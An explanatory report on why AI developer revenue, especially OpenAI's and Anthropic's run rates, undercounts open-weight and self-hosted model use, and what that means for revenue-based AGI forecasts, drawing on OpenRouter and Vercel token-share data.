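# Open-weight and self-hosted AI use that developer revenue does not count

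## What AI developer revenue counts and how it is used to forecast

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. People use these models to draft letters, write software, search through documents and do a growing range of other office work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn the most from selling them. Their revenue has grown so fast that some forecasters treat it as evidence about when AI will transform the economy. They reason that customers pay for what they find useful, so revenue roughly indicates how much real work the models do.

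But anyone can download some other models and run them without paying OpenAI, Anthropic or, usually, the models' developers. These models now do a large part of the work on some platforms, and leaving them out can bias a revenue-based forecast.

A model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer tunes during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic share the weights of their leading models only with a few licensed partners, so customers can only send requests and get answers. Such models are called closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, but may still keep the training data secret, and the licence may forbid some uses.

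Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It takes electricity and specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), so someone pays for every answer, whoever made the model. Sellers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one, with one rate per million tokens of input and another per million tokens of output.

A developer can produce a large number of tokens and earn little revenue from them. In early 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance said its Doubao models were producing 4 trillion tokens a day. The research group Epoch AI calculated that these tokens would bring in at most about $220 million a year at list prices, or about 15 cents per million tokens. Epoch thought even that was probably too high, since most of the tokens likely came from a free app.

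### Who gets the money for one request

Suppose a lawyer wants a summary of a long contract. The contract comes to 20,000 tokens and the summary to 1,000.

The lawyer could go straight to a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable closed models. If the law firm's software sends requests through the lab's API (the interface for programs), the firm pays by the token. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the summary costs 12.5 cents, all of which counts as the lab's revenue. With a monthly subscription, the lab gets the same fee whether the lawyer summarises one contract or fifty. With the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI earns only what its advertising brings in. So a good deal of closed-model use also adds little or nothing to revenue.

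Many firms would rather buy through the cloud provider that already stores their files. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The law firm then pays the cloud provider, which keeps a cut and passes on the rest. Reuters calculated from Anthropic's confidential prospectus that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar paid this way in 2025, according to a Chinese summary of the Reuters report (龙, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). At that rate, the provider would keep 2 cents of the lawyer's 12.5 cents.

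An open-weight model can be used in more ways, none of which brings revenue to a frontier lab. The developer may run its own paid service and collect the fees, as DeepSeek and Mistral do, but these businesses are small compared with the leaders.

The lawyer's request may instead go to a third-party host, a company that has downloaded the weights, runs them on its own or rented chips, and charges by the token. The developer usually gets none of that money, but there are exceptions. Meta said it had licensing agreements with cloud companies that hosted its Llama models, though Epoch AI judged that these did not bring Meta significant revenue.

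The law firm could also run the model itself. If it rents GPUs, it pays a cloud company by the hour, and no seller meters the tokens. If it owns the servers, it has paid a hardware maker once and keeps paying for power and staff. If it uses a laptop or phone, it may have no new expense except a little electricity. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Mac Studios, which are Apple desktop computers. Apple is paid for the computers, but Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, observes that Meta makes no money directly from the model.

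Last, the lawyer may never choose a model. They may pay for contract-review software whose vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers. If the vendor used Claude instead, the lawyer might pay the same subscription, and the vendor would pay Anthropic for API use, which is only part of what the lawyer pays.

| Channel | Whom the user pays | Does it enter frontier-lab revenue? |
|---|---|---|
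| Frontier lab's own service | The lab | Yes, though free use brings in little or nothing |
| Closed model bought through a cloud | The cloud provider, which passes on the lab's share | Anthropic books the full price; OpenAI books only its share of certain sales |
| Open-weight developer's own paid service | That developer | No |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | No |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | The company renting out the GPUs | No |
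| Open-weight model on owned servers | Hardware makers and the power company | No |
| Open-weight model on a laptop or phone | Nobody new, apart from electricity | No |
| Open-weight model inside another company's product | The product's maker | No |

### How large the revenue is

The usual headline figure for AI developer revenue is a run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of what it earned in the previous eleven months. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies one month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to Reuters Breakingviews as quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI also combines subscription income with a projection from recent usage, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs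 Growth*.

In August 2026, the Epoch AI newsletter post *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion, up from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026.

More recently, Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' account of a company filing, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its own expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The combined figure is about $131 billion, more than four times the January level. Most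 of that increase came before the August total. From then to the end of October, the sum grew by a quarter, which is an annual pace of 2.4 to 2.9 times, depending on the date assigned to the August total. The annual pace over the first part of 2026 was about 7.5 times.

A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than the revenue it has booked over the past year. Anthropic finished 2025 at a run rate of $9 billion but booked only about $4.6 billion that year. Growth in its booked revenue then slowed in 2026, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million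 between the second and third quarters. Those cuts presumably did not reduce use of Claude, so revenue growth understated the growth in use even for a closed model.

Data from the buyers' side look weaker still. Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that this spending rose only 1.65% in October. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion, or about 14%, in the same month, according to the Chinese news item *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (钛媒体, 2026). Both numbers can be right, because Ramp sees only its own customers. Kharazian also estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more worrying for anyone extrapolating. The trend could change quickly if those few buyers switched suppliers.

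Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue together also mixes two accounting methods. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, counting only the part it keeps. A lab uses gross booking if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and net booking if it is an agent. Anthropic regards itself as the principal.

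A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its figure by about 6% to 10%. On a run rate of $81 billion, that would be $5 billion to $8 billion. The prospectus supports this estimate. The fees that Reuters calculated for 2025, about $351 million, were between 7% and 8% of that year's revenue.

Booking cloud sales gross, with the cloud providers' cut included, hardly changes growth rates. 龙 reports that cloud providers' share of Anthropic's sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, so gross booking has added a little to its growth. If the providers took 16% of those sales throughout, the effect was about 6% in total over the two years, while revenue rose roughly twelvefold in 2025 alone.

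Epoch AI's estimates of developers' revenue for 2023 and 2024 count only what outside customers paid a company for its own models. They exclude value that a developer creates inside its own business, such as any improvement that AI summaries bring to Google Search. Epoch thought that for Google this internal value might be much larger than sales to customers. The estimates also exclude income from selling other companies' models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models through Azure and its Copilot products. Microsoft's AI business reportedly had annualized revenue of $13 billion in January 2025, perhaps the largest in the industry at the time. Amazon and Google may also earn a considerable amount from serving other developers' models.

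The $105 billion total has the same gaps, since it is the sum of two companies' sales. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. On that estimate, the two labs took in a little over half. Every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese labs and Mistral, was below $1 billion a year at last report, so most of the remainder must go to companies that are not dedicated model developers. Even an estimate of the whole market's revenue leaves out models running on machines their users already own.

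### From revenue to a date

The simpler of two well-known revenue-based arguments is an extrapolation. You and Bye start from the observation that $100 billion to $200 billion a year is already around one-thousandth of the world economy. If the frontier labs' revenue triples every year, it grows about tenfold every two years. Three tenfold steps make a factor of a thousand, so in about six years the revenue would equal today's world economy. In general, if W is the size of the world economy, R is present revenue and g is the factor by which revenue grows each year, the time needed is

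T = ln(W/R) / ln(g)

If W/R is 1,000, R takes 6.3 years to reach W if it triples every year and 10 years if it doubles. At 2.4 times a year, the slowest growth consistent with this autumn's figures, it takes about 8 years.

You and Bye say that the six-year figure is reached "very naively" and is not a reasonable forecast. They use it to argue that either growth slows within about six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy. They leave open how AI revenue would translate into economic output, but say that a new industry of more than $10 trillion a year would change the world dramatically by any measure.

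In their account, whether growth slows depends on how much of it comes from diffusion, as more people take up what models can already do, and how much comes from progress in the models. Growth from diffusion runs out after a few years. The release of ChatGPT caused OpenAI's revenue to jump more than tenfold, and growth then slowed to a tripling in 2024. Coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks on their own, may have caused a similar jump in 2026. If so, future growth depends partly on how many more such advances are to come. The autumn figures are consistent with a jump that is fading, but three months of data is too little to be confident.

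Thomas Larsen, one of the authors of the AI 2027 scenario, made a bolder argument early in 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Larsen's working definition was that AI research would slow down more if one took away the AIs than if one took away the humans. The argument has three steps:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025, and it may keep growing at that rate.
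2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. On the trend, Anthropic reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI arrives somewhere between those dates.

In the second step, Larsen set the floor at $100 billion because a lower one would have meant AGI during 2026, which seemed unlikely. The ceiling is $10 trillion because a single company earning that much would take in about a tenth of world output. That suggests an AI industry worth half of world output or more, which is hard to picture without AGI. Larsen trusted this step more than most other ways of predicting when AGI will arrive, because revenue follows real-world effects more directly than test scores or computing power do. Larsen found the first step dubious, expecting the trend to slow at some point.

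Critics disputed both premises. One objected to the floor by pointing out that Walmart earns about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to AGI. The reply was that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, whereas a sudden jump in AI revenue would reflect new things people want to buy. This seems only half right, because a company that replaces its bookkeepers with an AI subscription is also redirecting existing spending. Another critic objected to the ceiling and could imagine models not much better than today's earning $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for a decade. One defender conceded this and narrowed the claim to a company that reaches $10 trillion by 2029. There wouldn't have been time by then to build products around a mediocre model, so the model itself would have to be able to step into professional jobs.

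Anthropic's computing power was likely to triple each year, so for revenue to keep growing tenfold, the company would have to earn more than three times as much per unit of computing every year. That seemed a strong reason to doubt the trend would continue until Anthropic tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026. You and Bye raise a different problem, which is that Anthropic was catching up with and then overtaking a larger rival, and a company can do that only once. The two labs' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025, which is fast but well below tenfold.

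The most interesting objection is that the argument is circular, because nobody can earn $10 trillion a year from AI by 2028 without first having something like AGI. Predicting the revenue therefore means predicting AGI, and someone who expects AGI in twenty years will say that the revenue trend will break. The critic compared it to a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. If the doubling continues, the puppy will grow to a size only a mutant could reach, but that is no reason to believe the puppy is a mutant.

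One reply was that puppies are a poor comparison, since we have seen many puppies stop growing, while AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. The critic accepted the point about puppies but not the rest, arguing that the reasons for believing AI can automate the economy are the actual evidence, and that people should state them directly instead of relying on a revenue forecast. A second reply was that the argument looks circular only because it uses the word AGI. Without that word, the argument is that revenue measures how fast the models are improving, and that at the present speed Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The critic was content with that version.

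The objection seems correct about the top of Larsen's range but much weaker at the bottom. A forecast of $10 trillion assumes AGI. A run rate of $81 billion has already been observed, and someone with long timelines would have thought it unlikely a year or two ago, so they should move at least somewhat toward shorter ones. Only the observed revenue, not the forecast, is evidence for that change.

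So far Anthropic is close to Larsen's schedule. Two more months like October would bring its run rate to about $101 billion at the end of December, almost exactly the level required by Larsen's argument. But the run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and growing to $81 billion in three months is equivalent to growing 2.4 times a year. At that pace, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in the spring of 2032, more than three years later than on Larsen's trend.

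## Three views on how much the missing use matters

Larsen's argument uses revenue from one company, and You and Bye's uses revenue from two. These figures don't include requests to open-weight models, which now make up most requests on some platforms. The web-hosting company Vercel runs one such platform, AI Gateway, which lets developers reach many models through one interface. Open-weight models handled 56% of its tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

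Writers on AI disagree about how much the missing use matters. Some expect open models to produce more value than the closed labs do, but spread over so many companies that nobody adds it up. Others think that open models mostly do low-value work and that spending shows where the value is. Still others think a forecaster only needs to know what the newest models can do, which the leading lab's revenue tracks well enough. Most of these writers were addressing other questions, so their views on revenue-based forecasts sometimes have to be inferred.

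### Value spread over many companies

In June 2026 Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that open and closed models are on different exponentials. Lambert predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years, as part of an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing. But he also predicts that the companies around open models will together capture far more value, with the revenue divided among many of them.

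The reasoning is that a closed lab designs its model, software and server operations together as a single product that is hard to copy, while an open-weight model comes on its own. A business may need one company to host the open-weight model and another to help fine-tune it (train it further on the business's own examples). Each of those suppliers has competitors selling much the same thing, so prices fall towards cost. Low, predictable prices attract businesses that want to build their own tools for narrow jobs. Once such a business finds a model that does the job well enough, it keeps it, because switching is a lot of work. As fine-tuning gets easier, more jobs become worth doing this way.

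The essay is about business strategy, but it has a fairly clear implication for forecasters. If Lambert is right, the revenue of two labs will reflect a shrinking share of what AI does in the economy. Adding the hosting companies' revenue would only partly fix this, because a price close to cost is a poor measure of what the work is worth to the buyer.

However, this is mostly a claim about the 2030s. Lambert concedes that many businesses would like to switch to open models but find them too weak on unfamiliar tasks. Lambert also expects that people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and that the open-model economy "will take far longer" to develop. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, published in November, Lambert (2026) was still asking whether open-model inference is negligible compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the available measurements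 "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of open models, but Lambert had not seen either company break down usage by type of model. So someone could accept the whole June essay and still think that lab revenue missed very little AI use in 2026.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open software, has evidence that open models are already widespread. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey, run with the research firm SlashData, in which 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The report also describes uses that no revenue figure would include. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.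 These cases show that a model can be useful even when no one can sell it, but they can't be used to estimate how much use revenue misses, because speech and leaf-recognition models don't compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts a developer who tried an open model for an afternoon the same as one who runs it all day, and the same survey found that open models reach production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to the tools rather than the models. Developers complained more often about infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) than about poor performance (17%). If Mozilla is right, the missing use could grow quickly once the tools improve, even if open models never catch up with closed ones.

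A different complaint is that forecasts written as stories overlook or underestimate open models. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent within about three years. The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) points out that the scenario uses the term "open source" once, in an aside about activists. Another scenario, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, never uses it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* discusses open models but predicts that they will fall far behind. In 2025 they were only about a year behind and seemed to be catching up.

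The post is mainly about the danger that terrorists and hostile governments will get models that nobody can recall or restrict. Applying its argument to revenue is an interpretation, but a reasonable one. If a scenario should explain why capable models in the hands of millions of developers would change nothing, then a forecast that counts only what closed labs earn should explain it too.

### Spending as a guide to value

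One possible answer is that open-weight tokens are cheap because they are used for less valuable work. You and Bye treat revenue as a real-world check on how useful AI is. They say OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn more than half of the generative AI industry's revenue, seem to make up most of the frontier market.

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) defends the link between payment and usefulness. Schubert argues that the charge of hype is somewhat plausible for share prices and investment plans but much less so for consumption, because it would be strange to assume that people who use AI every day are wrong about what it does for them.

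The claim that use outside lab revenue is low-stakes is also a reconstruction, since neither source states it, but there is a decent argument for it. Suppose a closed model makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and an open one in 3%. If a mistake in a contract summary costs the law firm $100, the closed model saves it $2 per summary on average, far more than the 12.5 cents the summary costs. If a mistake in sorting customer emails costs 10 cents, the closed model saves a fifth of a cent per email on average, which may not cover the difference in price. Buyers who think this way will send their important work to the closed labs and everything else to whatever is cheapest.

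The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has survey evidence that big companies do favour closed models. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), it surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025. To approximate shares of spending, the firm asked how much of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each application, and compared them with public financial reports where it could. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, while Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Chinese open models, which were already popular with start-ups, had about 1%.

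Menlo attributes this to businesses caring more about quality than price. In mid-2025, BigDATAwire quoted Tim Tully, a partner at the firm, as saying of its previous survey that teams were "prioritizing real performance in production". The December report adds that people who use AI for coding care little about price and will pay more for a better model.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which ranks first in its survey. It has also invested in OpenRouter, a routing platform that carries a lot of open-model traffic, so its interests are mixed. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture firm, a16z, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of enterprise spending. The order at the top seems to depend a good deal on the survey, but closed labs get most of the money in both.

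The more serious problem is that respondents may not have known which models were inside the applications their companies bought. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made instead of building them. They also mention that Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its internal model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A manager who pays for Cursor would probably not think of that as open-model use.

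The fall from 19% to 11% also happened at least partly because Meta's Llama, the most common open model in large companies, had gone without a major release since April 2025. The fall is therefore weak evidence about 2026, when much better open models were available. Menlo's separate estimate that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025 leaves out inference and model serving by companies such as Amazon and Fireworks, which businesses pay to run open-weight models.

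A more recent count has a similar gap. The news site The Information added up the annualised revenue of 34 AI start-ups and got about $80 billion, of which OpenAI and Anthropic had 89%. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*, Sequoia and some other investors take this to show that model makers capture most of AI's value, though Sequoia was comparing model makers with application companies, not closed models with open ones. Digital Today notes that the count excluded listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, as well as AI cloud start-ups that rent Nvidia chips. The count could therefore easily miss a company that makes money by running other people's open-weight models.

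Even a complete count of spending would not show how much the missing use matters, because people often pay much less for something than it is worth to them. The email example shows how much better the closed model is at each job, but not how much the job is worth. Sorting a million emails could save a company a good deal of labour even if the tokens cost almost nothing. If the law firm moves its contract summaries to an open model that is nearly as good, the lab loses 12.5 cents per summary, but about the same work gets done.

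Open models can also reduce closed labs' revenue without taking any of their customers. Patience argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price", since a decent alternative that is nearly free limits what a closed lab can charge. Revenue then understates the value of even the lab's own models. So spending is reasonable evidence of where the most demanding work goes but poor evidence of how much work AI does in total.

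### Revenue as a gauge of the newest models

A forecaster may not need to know how much work AI does in total. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has used revenue in two ways, one of which does not involve the size of the whole market.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a simple extrapolation of revenue. In December 2025, frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight but preferred to extrapolate capabilities, because revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

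In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue to its main model, tied this time to capabilities instead of the calendar. The aim is to date the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and score, the revenue at a later score E is

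R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

The forecasters guess the leading company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives, use the formula to find the matching score, and then estimate when models will reach it. If they guessed $810 billion, ten times Anthropic's run rate in October, models would need another 15 points, which would take about a year at the August pace. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they use a current rate of five to seven times a year instead of the tenfold rate Anthropic has kept up for several years.

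This method needs only the leading model developer's revenue, and the forecasters explicitly leave out Nvidia. They compare what one company earns now with what such a company will earn later. Adding revenue from open-weight models would arguably make the measure worse, since much of it comes from models behind the frontier. This last argument is a reconstruction, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, came close to making it in his reply to *It Is Untenable*.

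Kokotajlo thought that in 2028 a minor lab might release an open-weight equivalent of the best model of February 2027. In the scenario, superintelligent AIs would by then already be working throughout the economy and the military. Kokotajlo wrote that a year is a long time in AI even now, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up AI research, a one-year lag "means irrelevance". Kokotajlo was not confident about this. The post's author did not accept the argument, and asked why a rogue AI that was terrifying in 2027 would not be worth mentioning in 2028, when anyone could download an equally capable one.

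How much the missing use matters depends largely on how fast the leading labs pull ahead of open-weight models. In Interconnects, Lambert calls the claim that self-improving AI will give closed labs an unassailable lead overblown. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models lagged by a little over four months, much less than the year that Kokotajlo and the post's author were debating. But a short lag before an intelligence explosion doesn't show that the lag would stay short during one, so this evidence can't settle their disagreement.

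There is also some disagreement about whose revenue to watch. In a discussion of the December model, one forecaster asked which revenue people wanted to extrapolate, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. Another participant thought companies serving AI to end users were the most useful indicators. Their growth shows whether better models keep leading to new successful products, which most companies don't manage repeatedly. This is a good reason to prefer OpenAI's revenue to Nvidia's, which depends on investment in AI as well as use of it. But companies that host open-weight models also serve end users, so by the same reasoning their revenue is worth watching alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

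Readers of the AI Futures Project's August post questioned whether revenue follows capability. One noted that if enough labs are close to the frontier, competition can reduce revenue while capability keeps rising. A good open-weight model would have the same effect, so it could distort this forecast by holding down the leading lab's prices, even though the method does not count open-model use. Another reader trusted revenue least of the model's inputs, because much of the 2026 figure comes from corporate pilot projects and from computing deals that the sellers finance. Such revenue can keep growing even when capability does not improve.

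The AI Futures Project acknowledges similar limits. Its formula leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much computing power goes to serving customers, and revenue may not be an exponential function of capability. The forecasters consider coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up engineers at the AI companies, the best guide, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would amount to an Automated Coder. Forecasts based on revenue, uplift and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete still gave similar dates. This somewhat encouraged the forecasters, but they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views.

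Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objected more broadly that narrow but useful tools could produce all this revenue without leading to AGI, and that extending a trend without explaining its cause is not a forecast. Tying revenue to capability does propose a cause, but the steep rise of both over the same few years doesn't establish it, because many other things rose steeply too, including the number of people who have heard of AI.

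Whether a forecaster can ignore open models depends on which event they are trying to date. The Automated Coder would probably appear first inside a leading lab, and the number of companies that sort their email with Qwen has little effect on when that happens. The case for leaving out open-weight use is strong for that forecast, apart from its effect on prices. The case is much weaker for an argument like You and Bye's, which compares AI revenue with the size of the world economy, because work done by an open model matters as much to that comparison as the same work done by Claude.

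### What would settle the disagreement

The views part on four questions:

1. How many tokens go to open-weight models? Routing platforms and hosting companies publish some figures, but their customers are largely developers who compare models and prices. Those developers may use open models much more than everyone else does.
2. How much use does nobody observe? A model on a company's own servers or on a laptop need not report to anyone. If there is a lot of this, even perfect data from the platforms would leave most of the omission out.
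3. How much is an open-weight token worth compared with a closed one? Suppose open models handled 56% of all tokens everywhere, as they did on Vercel's gateway. If their tokens were worth as much as closed ones, frontier-lab revenue would miss at least 56% of the value of AI use. If they were worth a tenth as much, open models would account for only about 11% of it. The fraction of total value that frontier-lab revenue leaves out is the missing share, written u.
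4. Is the missing share changing? If u stays constant, revenue gives too low a figure for the size of AI but the right figure for its growth. If u is rising, revenue growth is too low as well. Menlo's survey has open models losing ground in large American companies during 2025, while on Vercel's gateway they reached a majority for the first time in 2026. Lambert expects their share of inference to rise steadily for years.

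## Open-weight shares on OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks

OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks each run a router, so they can see which model handled a request and how many tokens it used. All three publish data on how many tokens go to open-weight models. In June 2026, open-weight models had about 69% of the tokens that went to the leading models on OpenRouter. In July, they had 36% on Vercel's gateway and about 7% on Databricks'.

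The open-weight share has risen steeply on OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks. All three companies benefit from the rise, because a customer who wants only one lab's models has little need for a router. Their token counts are probably still accurate. The bigger problems are that each company counts different things and none has typical customers.

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter has the longest record. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the venture firm a16z, could see the model, token count and billing country for each request, but not the text. OpenRouter had millions of users, more than half of the usage came from outside the United States, and creative role-play was surprisingly popular alongside coding. Its users therefore probably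 include more hobbyists and fewer large companies than the market as a whole.

The study treats a model as open if its weights are public, no matter which company serves it. It totals input and output tokens by week, counting any reasoning tokens as output.

By late 2025 open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens. Their share jumped when strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out and stayed up after the release weeks, which suggests that people were using the models for real work, not just trying them out. Aubakirova and colleagues described the split as an equilibrium at roughly 30%.

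This equilibrium lasted about half a year at most. In June 2026 Tunguz, a venture investor, calculated from OpenRouter's data that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens going to named models. OpenRouter's main chart names only the ten largest models and groups the rest under "Others", so it doesn't show whether the open-weight share is higher or lower among the rest.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early September also fit a large open-weight majority. The top ten models had processed about 76 trillion tokens. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, is certainly closed, and it had processed 12.9 trillion. A preview of Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked first with 14.7 trillion. Tencent released the weights of the previous model, Hy3, but the preview may be closed. Open-weight models had 83% of the top ten's tokens if the preview is open, and 64% if it is closed. Claude models,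 which are closed, were all outside the top ten, so the open-weight share of all traffic was probably lower than either figure.

Total traffic has grown even faster than the open-weight share. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, 29 times the 7.18 trillion it handled in the same week a year earlier. The earlier number agrees with a16z's *State of AI* announcement of the study, which put traffic at more than 1 trillion tokens a day. If the open-weight share in November was still about 69%, open-weight tokens grew roughly sixtyfold over the year and closed tokens roughly thirteenfold. On that assumption, use of closed models on OpenRouter grew faster than Anthropic's revenue, even though they lost a lot of share there.

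The Chinese share of tokens can be very different from the open-weight share, even though many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Averaged over the weeks of the study, Chinese open-weight models had 13.0% of tokens, open-weight models from elsewhere had 13.7%, and closed models from outside China had 70%. The remaining 3% or so presumably went to closed Chinese models. Using the Chinese share to estimate open-weight use would therefore have missed about half of open-weight tokens, including those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and wrongly counted some closed-model tokens.

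Chinese models have a larger share of open-weight use when measured by total tokens than by weekly average. Models from the ten biggest open-weight developers processed 33.8 trillion tokens over the period, and five Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot) account for 69% of that. The weekly average is lower because it gives a quiet week in late 2024 the same weight as a busy one a year later, by which time Chinese models were much more widely used.

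### Vercel

Vercel's customers use AI Gateway largely to run models inside their own products. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which began with data for April 2026, covers tens of trillions of tokens a month. Coding agents are the largest use. In June, products for businesses accounted for 46% of the tokens and 60% of the spending, while products for consumers accounted for 43% of the tokens and 26% of the spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

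Vercel reports the token share and the spend share of open-weight models, so its data is more useful than OpenRouter's for judging how much AI use developer revenue does not count. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Month of data, 2026 | Open-weight token share | Open-weight spend share | Average closed price ÷ average open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later restated as 13% | Under 4% | At least 3 |
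| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| September (October report) | Over 70% | – | – |

The July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and the August figures from Kitson. *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026), published on 19 October, reports that the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway exceeded 70% for the first time. Each of Vercel's reports covers the previous month, so this figure should be for September. The share was below 10% in December 2025, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

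The open-weight shares in Vercel's July and August reports count only tokens from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai models served by the labs themselves. They exclude GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, as well as Moonshot's Kimi when another company hosts it. Vercel calls this count conservative, and the true open-weight share of its gateway must have been higher. The shares therefore cover only use for which the model's developer is paid.

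Vercel restated April's share from 11% to 13%, which suggests that its method may have changed by the September report. It warns that it may revise earlier months as its methodology develops. Its price data may also have been revised. Vercel originally reported that the average price per token was flat in June, but Kitson's account of the September report describes August as the third monthly fall in a row, which makes June a fall too. The shares for July (36%) and August (56%) may therefore come from different methods. If July needed the same proportional correction as April, its share would be about 43%, and the increase in August would shrink from 20 points to 13.

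Daily readings suggest that most of the jump was real. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports an open-weight share of 28.4% on 24 June, close to the monthly figure of 29%, and 62% on 22 August. The share therefore more than doubled in two months, unless Vercel changed how it counts daily shares between those dates.

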